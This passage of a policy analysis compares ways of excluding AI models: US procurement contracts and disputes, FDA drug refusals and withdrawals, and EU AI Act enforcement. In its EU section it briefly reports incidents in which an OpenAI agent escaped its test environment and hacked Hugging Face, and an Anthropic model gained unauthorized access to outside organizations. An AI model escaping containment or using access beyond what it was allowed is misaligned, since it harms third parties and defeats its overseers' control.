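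A vendor shows compliance mainly through documents. Under the memorandum, agencies should obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a description of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies can request more, such as the results of bias evaluations, but under the order they should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Supplying documents is much easier for a developer than passing a test, but it gives the agency less evidence.

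It is harder to say what counts as a breach. The order's neutrality principle forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, except for judgments that the user asks for or can readily see. One slanted answer is weak evidence of a breach, because models produce bad answers that nobody intended. A pattern of slanted answers would be stronger evidence, particularly if the developer's instructions to the model explained it. But the agency's reporting system collects outputs, and an agency could easily treat many complaints as proof of a breach.

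The consequences can go beyond losing the contract. McCarter & English warn that a developer could be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover triple damages from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. A developer that honestly misjudged its model should not be liable, but one that hid contrary test results might be.

GSA's draft standard clause for AI, published in March 2026 for the government-wide contracts it manages, goes further than the two principles. It would allow agencies to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and prohibit refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies. It would also make the contractor responsible for the compliance of the company whose model it supplies. Signed contracts may differ from this draft.

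Under terms like these, Anthropic's two restrictions would have breached a contract with any agency. One office could also complain to a developer that its model helps with hacking, while another complains that the same model refuses a lawful request to write an exploit. A contract could reduce the risk of such conflicting complaints by naming the model version, the test and the pass mark. OMB already encourages agencies to agree on measurable terms such as error rates.

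### Termination, removal costs and disputes

One of the two main ways an agency can end a contract is termination for convenience, which doesn't require it to prove that the vendor did anything wrong. Under the usual terms for commercial products, the agency pays for work already done and reasonable costs caused by the termination, but not for the vendor's expected future profits. The vendor can challenge the decision as made in bad faith, but that is very hard to prove.

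In a termination for cause, the agency claims that the vendor broke the contract. The Federal Circuit held in *Lisbon Contractors, Inc. v. United States* (1987) that the government bears the burden of proving that the termination was justified. If the government fails to prove this, the termination normally becomes a termination for convenience, and the vendor receives the payment due for that type of termination.

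Who pays to remove a model also depends on the reason for removal. The July 2025 order requires new contracts for language models to charge "decommissioning costs" to the vendor if the agency terminates for noncompliance after giving the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. These costs could be large if the agency has built the model into many of its systems, so the vendor has good reason to contest the alleged breach even if it no longer expects to keep the customer.

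The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets the procedure for disputes between a vendor and an agency. A vendor that wants money must submit a written claim to the contracting officer and certify any claim over $100,000. The officer must decide within 60 days or, for a claim over $100,000, tell the vendor within that time when to expect a decision. A vendor can appeal a termination for cause without first submitting a claim, because the termination is itself a decision. The agency must issue a similar written decision to claim removal costs from the vendor. After receiving a decision, the vendor has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

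Either tribunal decides the facts afresh. If an agency terminated a contract because a model failed a test that the contract required it to pass, and the developer replied that the testers had switched off the model's filter, the judges would hear evidence and decide who was right. This is a much fuller review of the facts than Anthropic got from the D.C. Circuit, or than a contractor can expect when it challenges a debarment in court.

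An agency can avoid that hearing fairly easily by terminating for convenience or letting the contract expire. The exclusion stays in force during the case. A vendor that wins usually gets money and a corrected record, but the agency doesn't have to take the model back. Many developers can't use the procedure directly because they sell through a reseller or a larger contractor, and generally only the company that signed the contract with the government can bring a claim.

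The money may not be worth pursuing either. GSA negotiated a price of 42 cents for Grok. At that price, a wrongly terminated vendor would recover almost nothing for the lost contract, while removing its model could cost thousands of times the price.

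## How the FDA refuses and withdraws products

An agency that ends a contract for convenience doesn't have to prove anything about the AI model it is giving up. A drug maker, by contrast, has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will let anyone sell it. The FDA has refused and withdrawn drugs on test evidence for decades, so an AI licensing agency would probably look to its procedures first. Those procedures are thorough but slow. For example, the drug Makena stayed on sale for about four years after a trial failed to confirm that it worked.

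### What the maker has to prove

Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show" that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to decide. The maker must also provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. That evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts, and it must allow such experts to responsibly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. One such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms its result.

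Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the maker, and so does leaving out a safety test that was reasonably applicable.

"Substantial evidence" has a weaker meaning on appeal. A court must accept the FDA's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, meaning only enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the same findings.

### Agreeing on the trial in advance

A drug maker can ask the FDA to agree on the design and size of its main effectiveness trials before they begin. If the request is reasonable, the agency must meet with the maker and put any agreement in writing. Once testing starts, the FDA can't change the agreed terms unless the maker consents or the head of the reviewing division identifies a substantial scientific issue that is essential to judging the drug. The division head must explain that issue in writing and offer the maker a meeting. An agreement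 doesn't guarantee approval, since the drug can still fail the trial.

Makena's history shows what can happen when the FDA is not involved in planning a trial. The drug's first major trial had finished before the FDA's drug center had any involvement, according to the FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022). The trial counted births before 37 weeks, but the center wanted to know whether the babies were healthier. When the original maker applied for approval in 2006, outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that the measure was not an adequate substitute for evidence about the babies' health. The FDA did not approve the drug until 2011.

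For an AI evaluation, the agency and the developer could agree on the model version, the filters, the number of attempts, the scoring rules and the pass mark, though the agency would have to keep the prompts secret. CAISI already commits to its benchmarks before some tests, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the developer has no say in which ones it chooses.

The exception for new scientific issues would matter more for AI than it does for drugs. If someone publishes an effective new jailbreak halfway through an evaluation, the agency should be able to consider it, but it should have to explain why the new attack is essential to judging the model and let the developer respond.

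### Refusal and appeal

Vanda Pharmaceuticals applied in 2018 to sell tasimelteon, an approved treatment for a rare sleep disorder, as a treatment for jet lag. The long dispute that followed went through nearly every stage of the refusal process. Judge Garcia (2025) described it in *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*.

When the FDA is not ready to approve an application, it sends the maker a complete response letter explaining the defects and suggesting how to fix them. Vanda received one in 2019. The drug center doubted that the company's trials measured the right symptoms, and called one of the trials' tools, a scale on which people rate their own sleepiness, "not fit-for-purpose". After such a letter, the maker can revise the application, withdraw it or ask for an opportunity for a hearing.

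The maker can also appeal within the agency. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 10.75, lets an outside party ask an employee's supervisor to review a decision, and continue up the chain of command. The reviewer ordinarily uses the existing file, and sends the matter back down if the maker has new information. For drug applications, the agency calls this formal dispute resolution. Vanda used this process twice and lost both times. It had offered to accept a narrower approval, covering only insomnia from jet lag, but the reviewers wouldn't consider that because Vanda had not proposed it before the 2019 letter.

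Device makers have a stronger right to an explanation. Section 517A of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act entitles them to a substantive summary of the scientific and regulatory rationale for a significant decision on their product, including any significant disagreements and how the agency resolved them. The maker then has 30 days to request review by a more senior official, who normally must decide within 45 days, or within 30 days of a meeting if the maker requests one. The same rule would help an excluded AI developer. If one government tester thought the scoring was too harsh and a supervisor disagreed, the developer could focus its appeal on that disagreement.

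In June 2022 Vanda asked for an opportunity for a hearing, and two months later the FDA issued the formal notice. The statute gives the agency 180 days from the filing of an application to approve it or offer this opportunity, unless the two sides agree to a longer period. Vanda received its notice about four years after applying, partly because it spent much of that time in meetings and internal appeals.

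A maker can request a hearing, but the FDA can refuse the request and reject the application based on the written record if there is no genuine dispute about an important fact. The Supreme Court accepted this practice in 1973, in a case about withdrawals, because many hearings would otherwise be futile. Under FDA rules, an order refusing a hearing must explain in detail why each study falls short or why the maker has raised no real factual issue.

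By early 2024 Vanda's application had been pending for almost 2,000 days, and a court ordered the FDA to decide it or hold a hearing, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda touts 'landmark' win over FDA in yearslong dispute*. The FDA rejected it on February 29 without a hearing. Vanda said that for at least a decade the agency had denied every request for a hearing on whether a new drug was approvable, Pharmaceutical Executive reported. If so, drug makers' right to a hearing rarely led to one.

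### What counts as a real dispute

The FDA defined jet lag as disturbed sleep plus impairment the next day. Vanda's trials measured sleep by recording brain activity, but for next-day impairment they relied on participants' ratings of how sleepy or alert they felt. The FDA said Vanda had merely assumed that those ratings reflected impairment. This was an argument about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

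Vanda had submitted five expert declarations. Two sleep experts explained at length, citing studies, why the ratings track how well people function. The FDA objected that some of those studies used Swedish or Chinese volunteers, and that people might not realize "rather alert" means less alert than "alert". In August 2025, the D.C. Circuit set aside the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing. As Garcia explained, the agency had to show that Vanda's evidence was "conclusively deficient", and a disagreement between qualified experts doesn't meet that test.

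Vanda won only in part, because the court upheld the FDA's definition of jet lag and its refusal to consider the narrower use so late. The court also declined to hear a constitutional objection because Vanda had not raised it with the agency, as the statute generally requires. A maker has 60 days to appeal a final refusal, and the FDA's order stays in effect during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

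The law firm Arnold & Porter's *The Demise of FDA's Administrative Summary Judgment Standard* (2025) warns that makers may now hire experts to manufacture disputes. This is a fair worry, especially for AI, where experts disagree about almost every evaluation. An agency can reduce the problem by writing precise rules, since courts defer more to the FDA when it rejects an application under a precise rule than when it relies on a general standard such as "adequate and well-controlled". An AI agency that published an exact requirement could turn away models that plainly missed it without a hearing, but it should expect to hold many hearings if its only standard was that models must be "safe".

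Vanda's victory led to another review, but the FDA rejected Hetlioz again in January 2026. Fierce Pharma's *Vanda's shares drop after 2nd FDA rejection for Hetlioz* reported that, according to Vanda, the FDA acknowledged that the trials had positive results but said they were not "sufficiently analogous to actual jet travel". Two of the main trials took place in a laboratory, without a flight. An AI developer could similarly object that a government test differs too much from real conditions if it lets the model attack a simulated network with no defenders.

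### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. In its first major trial, which ran from 1999 to 2002 with 463 women, 37 percent of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo.

The FDA approved Makena through accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs that treat serious conditions. A drug's maker can rely on an early measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, but generally has to run another trial to confirm that benefit. Makena's confirmatory trial had 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the trial that supported its approval. It found no statistically significant effect on early births or on the babies' health.

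| Date | What happened | Time since approval |
|---|---|---|
| February 3, 2011 | The FDA approves Makena | |
| 2019 | The confirmatory trial shows no benefit | About 8 years |
| October 5, 2020 | The drug center proposes withdrawal | 9 years, 8 months |
| August 18, 2021 | The FDA's chief scientist grants a hearing | 10 years, 6 months |
| October 17–19, 2022 | The hearing takes place | 11 years, 8 months |
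| January 19, 2023 | The presiding officer recommends withdrawal | 11 years, 11 months |
| April 6, 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval, effective the same day | 12 years, 2 months |

Makena therefore stayed on the market for two and a half years after the FDA's own drug center concluded that it should be withdrawn, even though the procedure was supposed to be expedited. The maker had only 15 days to request a hearing and 30 more to submit its data, though it got an extension. The agency had no comparable deadlines. It took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to prepare for it, during which the two sides argued over documents and the questions for the advisory panel. Inexperience may explain some of the delay, since this was only the second hearing of its kind, according to Citeline's *Makena Follows Avastin's Path With US FDA Hearing On Accelerated Approval Withdrawal*.

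The hearing seems to have been fair. The FDA's acting commissioner, who had worked on Makena earlier, stepped aside. The presiding officer, Witten, came from the agency's biologics center, not the drug center that wanted the withdrawal (Witten 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*). She asked both sides what expertise the panel needed, and ten of its 16 members were practicing obstetricians. Each side could question the other. All the decision-makers still worked for the FDA, but this was much better than the Pentagon's arrangement, in which the official negotiating with Anthropic also wrote the risk assessment.

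Covis Pharma, which owned Makena by then, agreed that the confirmatory trial had not shown a benefit. It argued that the trial had enrolled too many women at low risk, most of them outside the United States, and that Makena might still work for women at higher risk. It cited a subgroup of 87 women in which the drug appeared to help, and asked to keep selling Makena to such patients while it ran another trial. Supporters also worried that withdrawal would take away the only approved treatment for Black women, who have a higher rate of premature birth.

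The drug center replied that Covis had chosen this subgroup after seeing the results, and that neither trial showed a greater benefit for any properly defined group. An AI developer would deserve the same skepticism if it searched a failed evaluation for prompts on which its model did well.

The panel voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during further study. Thirteen members voted that the evidence did not show that Makena worked, one voted that it did, and one abstained. Several pointed out that nobody had proved the drug useless either. The FDA could withdraw Makena without such proof, because it had to find only that the drug was no longer shown to be effective.

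Covis had to overcome the doubt about Makena, but it could keep selling the drug during the dispute. The delay in withdrawing it exposed women to known risks, including blood clots, for no proven benefit. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, by contrast, applied throughout the company's case in the D.C. Circuit.

Some doctors and patients didn't wait for the FDA. Covis told the hearing that use of the treatment had fallen by 45 percent since the confirmatory trial was published. Publishing a sound evaluation of an AI model might likewise persuade many buyers to drop the model before any formal exclusion takes effect.

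Covis eventually agreed to withdraw Makena but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA refused to delay, BioPharma Dive reported. By then, Congress had changed the withdrawal procedure for later cases. The FDA handled the cancer drug Pepaxto under the new rules, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal*.

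### Acting before the hearing

The government can act much faster if a drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend its approval immediately, but must promptly notify the maker and offer an expedited hearing. The Secretary can't delegate this power, even to the head of the FDA. The best-known example is from 1977, when the health secretary suspended approval of the diabetes drug phenformin because some patients had developed a deadly buildup of acid in the blood.

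Makena was not an obvious case for this power, because the main complaint was that the drug didn't work, and its known risks had been on the label for years.

A similar division would make sense for AI. If testers found that a widely available model reliably helped people build a biological weapon, a few months of hearings could be too long. If a model had merely not been shown to resist hijacking as well as its rivals, the agency could usually hear from the developer first and warn users in the meantime. Requiring a cabinet secretary to sign the order personally would discourage routine use of the emergency power, but it isn't a complete safeguard. Hegseth personally invoked the urgency exception against Anthropic, and the judges who reviewed his two designations disagreed about whether there was any urgency.

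The FDA also has a quicker procedure for drugs still in trials. It can stop a trial with a "clinical hold" if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. The agency has to specify the information behind the hold and confirm it in writing. If the maker asks in writing for the hold to end and supplies enough supporting information, the FDA must answer with written reasons within 30 days. This procedure is probably a better model for AI than anything in the Makena case, because the agency can act immediately but must still answer the developer by a deadline.

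### When the evidence requirements change

FDA guidance can also leave a maker unsure what the agency will accept. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids complained that the agency had told applicants they could leave out certain evidence, then rejected their applications for lacking it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court where e-cigarette makers had reason to prefer to file, agreed with them and called the change a "surprise switcheroo".

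The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in April 2025. Under the change-in-position doctrine, an agency that departs from an earlier position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider whether people had seriously relied on the old position. The Court found that the FDA had not changed its position. According to National Law Review's summary of the ruling, the Fifth Circuit had been too quick to treat ambiguous, heavily caveated guidance as a definite commitment.

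According to SCOTUS Oral Arguments and Opinions' *Opinion Summary* (2025), the makers alleged that the FDA had changed its position on the kind of scientific evidence they needed, whether they had to compare their products with others, and how it would treat different types of device. The Court found the denials consistent enough with the earlier guidance on all three points. It also held that a company's belief about how the agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) notes.

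The remaining issue was that the FDA had not considered the companies' marketing plans, which described how they would keep the products away from children. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Circuit had applied the wrong test for deciding whether such a mistake was harmless, and told it to reconsider. WLF, a legal group that had supported the companies, explains in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) that the mistake might not have mattered because the agency had read very similar plans from other companies and rejected those applications anyway.

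Suppose an AI agency's guidance says that developers can "generally" rely on a particular public jailbreak test. A developer submits a model that passed the test, and four months later the agency fails the model on a newer, harder one. After *Wages*, the developer would probably lose in court, because "generally" leaves the agency room to ask for more. The developer would have a better case if the guidance had named the test and the pass mark without qualification, and if the developer had spent money preparing for them. Even then, a court would probably let the agency switch tests as long as it admitted the change, explained it and took the developer's reliance into account.

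As with the marketing plans, an agency that ignored a developer's evidence about a model's output filter might still win by showing that it had examined and rejected nearly identical filters from other companies.

*Wages* sets a minimum that courts will enforce, and an agency can easily do better. It could tell applicants when a test changes, explain what the new test measures and let them try again before it decides. This matters more for smaller developers, which are less likely to have staff who can guess what the agency will want next. *Wages* also gives agencies an incentive to write vague guidance, because their later decisions are less likely to contradict it. That is a good argument for binding written agreements like the ones drug makers can get for their trials.

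### How well the comparison holds

Makena's active ingredient and dose didn't change, so the FDA could use a trial that ended in 2002 as evidence in 2011 and argue about it again in 2022. The agency withdrew the generic versions too, because they contained the same drug. AI developers replace their models so often that a two-and-a-half-year proceeding would usually end after the disputed version had gone out of use. The regulator would then have to drop the case or apply its finding to a newer model it had never tested.

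The FDA has also had to deal with products that change. Since late 2022, the law has let makers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, get a plan for future changes approved in advance. They don't need a new application for changes that stay within the plan. This works best when the maker can predict the effects of a change. A new filter might fit, but a newly trained model probably wouldn't.

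Drug trials also have endpoints (the outcomes that decide success) chosen in advance, so Covis could hardly deny that the confirmatory trial had failed. The measures used in AI evaluations are less settled, and developers can often find a plausible objection to the scoring. But drug endpoints are sometimes disputed too. Vanda and the FDA spent years arguing over what a sleepiness scale measures, and the FDA's own advisers rejected the main endpoint of Makena's first trial.

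AI tests go out of date faster than drug trials, because people discover new attacks and old test questions leak into training data. The FDA can withdraw a drug on the basis of "tests by new methods" that didn't exist when it approved the drug, but except in an emergency it must first give the maker notice and an opportunity for a hearing. An AI agency could sensibly follow the same rule, which would let it update its tests without immediately invalidating every past approval.

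Retesting an AI system is often much faster than retesting a drug. The FDA's drug center estimated that another Makena trial would take at least a decade if the drug stayed on the market. Testers can often rerun an AI evaluation within days, using both their own settings and the developer's preferred ones. For many disputes, a rerun would settle more than a hearing would, and an agency could offer it as the first stage of appeal. It wouldn't help if the two sides disagreed about whether the test measured real danger, and that kind of question kept Vanda in dispute for years.

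The FDA also approves a drug for particular uses, and an AI agency could do the same. For example, it could clear a model for drafting documents but not for controlling other software. Vanda and Covis both asked for a narrower approval only after the FDA had objected to the broader one. Vanda asked too late, and Covis lacked the evidence to support its request. A developer would do better to propose a limited use from the start and test the model for that use.

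## The European Union's power to restrict a model

The European Union lets developers release general-purpose AI models without prior approval, whereas the FDA decides whether a drug can go on sale. Since August 2026, the EU has had the power to take these models off the market under the AI Act, a 2024 law covering all 27 member states. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes made to the Act by the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026.

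The Act distinguishes models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, from systems, which are products built on models, such as ChatGPT. National authorities enforce the rules for most systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

### When one country bans a system

Each country has market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that removes unsafe toys from shops. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of no more than 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must provisionally ban or restrict the system in its own country.

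It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. The deadlines are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits, such as some kinds of manipulation.

| Step | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other states or the Commission object | Within 3 months of the notification | Within 30 days |
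| Commission decides, if there is an objection | Within 6 months of the notification | Within 60 days |

If nobody objects in time, the law treats the ban as justified, and the other member states must take appropriate measures. If there is an objection, the Commission consults the company and the country that imposed the ban before deciding. If the Commission upholds the ban, all member states must restrict the system. Otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it. The ban can stay in force throughout, so a system could be wrongly excluded for six months even if every deadline is met.

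The rule about silence is risky for developers. Regulators elsewhere have little reason to check another country's ban, so a ban based on one mistaken evaluation could spread across the EU without review. But the notification must include the company's arguments, so a developer that thinks the testers used the wrong settings should say so in its first reply, where all the other regulators will see it.

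A system does not breach the Act merely by failing a safety test. According to the recital reproduced by Springlex, the Article 79 procedure covers prohibited systems, systems that break the transparency rules, and "high-risk" systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring. Article 79 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the amending law on EUR-Lex postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, a general chatbot that fails a jailbreak test may well have broken no rule that a national authority can enforce.

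Article 80 of the AI Act covers companies that wrongly classify a system as not high-risk. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, which can also lead to a ban if the company doesn't correct it. Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The Commission reviews these demands but has no deadline for doing so.

### Systems built on the developer's own model

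The Omnibus moved oversight of many of the best-known AI products from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office now has exclusive power over systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. A national authority with concerns about ChatGPT, for example, must send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

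The procedure for these systems gives the company more protection. Before it finds a breach, the AI Office must send the company preliminary findings and explain what measures it is considering. The company can see the file, subject to exceptions for confidential and internal documents. It can also offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of finding a breach. If the Office rejects the commitments as inadequate, it must give reasons.

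The Office must publish its decisions and name the companies. Publication helps other developers learn what counts as a breach, but it also adds to the stigma.

### From an alert to a recall

For general-purpose models, the Commission has a separate set of powers:

1. Alerts and complaints. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Companies that build products on a model can also complain about its developer.
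2. Information requests. The Commission can demand documents and other information. It must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines.
3. Evaluation. The AI Office can test the model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models.
4. Measures. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
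5. Fines. These can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.

At several points the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, but it doesn't have to.

Article 93 of the AI Act oddly sets the vaguest test for the harshest measure, restricting or recalling a model. The Commission can ask for a risk to be reduced only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, but it can ask for a model to be restricted or recalled whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably make up for some of this vagueness by applying the general EU principle of proportionality, under which the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. The article calls these measures "requests", but the Commission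 can fine a developer that ignores one.

The Act doesn't define a pass mark either. El Filali and Bedar point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to use evaluation methods "reflecting the state of the art" but offers little guidance on what that means. A developer can therefore argue that the Commission's test is out of date or badly designed, and the Commission can say the same about the developer's test.

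The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and any level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see what the testers are doing. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions, but it also leaves the developer without its own record of the test, so it will have to use the Commission's file to find any mistakes the testers make.

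The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It must consider their ties to AI developers, including contracts in the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

### First use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 providers.

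OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

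On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a recall or any other restriction by early December.

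It might have trouble doing so over these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, since the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), or about one for each provider that received a request. The office will probably have to rely on outside experts or developers' own tests for much of its evidence.

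### Reasons, a hearing and the urgency exception

The Act takes its basic procedural rights from Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on policing products. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company promptly and explain how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. It can skip this step if the matter is too urgent to wait, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

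That last duty is valuable because the authority can't file away the company's late response and wait for a lawsuit. But the same authority carries out the review, and it may be reluctant to admit that it banned a product by mistake.

The Commission's 2026 rules on proceedings, in force since August 10, now let it order interim measures against a general-purpose model. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep the model off the market for a "prima facie" breach (one that looks likely at first sight) before opening formal proceedings. The rules set no end date for the order and no deadline for opening proceedings afterward, whereas the US airlift board's emergency orders lapsed after 30 days unless the board opened proceedings.

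CCIA Europe, a technology trade group, objected to a draft of this rule in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026). It argued that the Act lets the Commission order interim measures against systems but not models, and that the draft didn't give developers a right to be heard. The Commission kept the power to order interim measures against models.

The first objection is stronger because the Act authorizes the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and an interim ban arguably falls under neither. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that Article 18 already allows for urgent cases. The second matters less because Article 94 of the Act applies Article 18 to model developers whether or not the rules repeat it. The first developer to receive an interim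 order will probably raise both objections in court.

### Seeing the file

A developer facing a fine has fuller rights than Article 18 alone gives it. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding evidence in annexes. The developer can then ask to see the file.

The developer gets all the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file, normally without redactions, and they may not share it with the developer. This protects rivals' secrets, but it keeps the material from the developer's own engineers, who are best placed to spot a testing mistake. The outside experts can ask for a version they can show the developer, but they must ask within a week and show that it is indispensable.

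The right of access excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. If the panel's members disagreed about what a test meant, the developer might never find out. A US device maker, by contrast, is entitled to a summary of significant disagreements within the FDA. It is unclear whether the testers' raw transcripts count as internal documents. The developer should get them if the preliminary findings mention them, so its access may depend on how the Commission writes those findings.

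The bigger problem is that these rights apply only in proceedings about fines. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model before opening any such proceedings, and the rules then guarantee neither the 21 days nor this access to the file. The developer would have to rely on Article 18 and on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone a right to be heard and to see their own file. It is strange that the detailed safeguards cover only fines, since losing the whole European market will usually cost a developer more.

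### Contesting a systemic-risk designation

Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, including testing for dangerous behavior and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, based on criteria such as their capabilities and number of users.

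Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at that point that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof.

A developer that the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision, so the developer can't use it to argue that the original decision was wrong and must instead go to court quickly.

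A case under another EU law suggests how long a court challenge might take. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act in November 2023. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024 and rejected the challenge in July. The case took eight months, which is fast for that court but long compared with the usual time between AI releases.

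### How closely the EU courts look

National courts review national bans. A developer normally has about two months to ask the General Court to annul a Commission decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Challenging the decision doesn't automatically suspend it. To get a suspension, the developer has to show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and the EU courts rarely accept that lost revenue is irreparable.

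The European Commission's *Article 101* text gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. For a restriction or recall, the court can only decide whether the measure was lawful.

On complex technical questions, the EU courts ask whether the institution made a "manifest error", not whether they agree with it. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must still check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, that it includes all the relevant information, and that it can support the conclusion.

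The courts give the institutions more discretion where public health is at stake. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) concerned an EU ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to people, but the court upheld the ban because the institutions may take precautions before a risk is proven. However, they can't act on a purely hypothetical risk, and if they reject their scientists' advice, they must give scientific reasons of comparable quality. The Commission could probably restrict an AI model on incomplete evidence, but only if it addressed any contrary opinion from its own scientific panel.

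EU courts can annul a decision because of a technical mistake. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens. EU experts had relied on a study of rats that inhaled the powder. To judge whether the dose had overloaded the rats' lungs, the experts used the density of single particles, although the particles clump together and take up more space. The Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2025. A developer could make a similar argument if it showed that the Commission had tested its model at an unrealistic setting, and this case suggests that the argument might succeed.

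A developer may do better still by challenging the procedure. In a 1991 case brought by the Technical University of Munich, the Commission had refused to exempt a Japanese electron microscope from import duty because, it said, a European model was just as good. The Court of Justice found that the Commission's expert group lacked the necessary scientific background, that the university had had no chance to explain its needs, and that the Commission had not given adequate reasons. It held that procedural rights matter even more when an institution has wide technical discretion. Even if judges can't easily assess whether a jailbreak test is sound, they can check whether the testers were qualified and whether the developer was heard.

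### Italy acts first

The best European examples of regulators restricting an AI system before hearing from its provider come from data protection law. On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect and without hearing from the company first. The Garante said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent data breach.

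OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and met the Garante within a week. On April 11 the Garante published a list of requirements for the company, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check, and restored the service on April 28.

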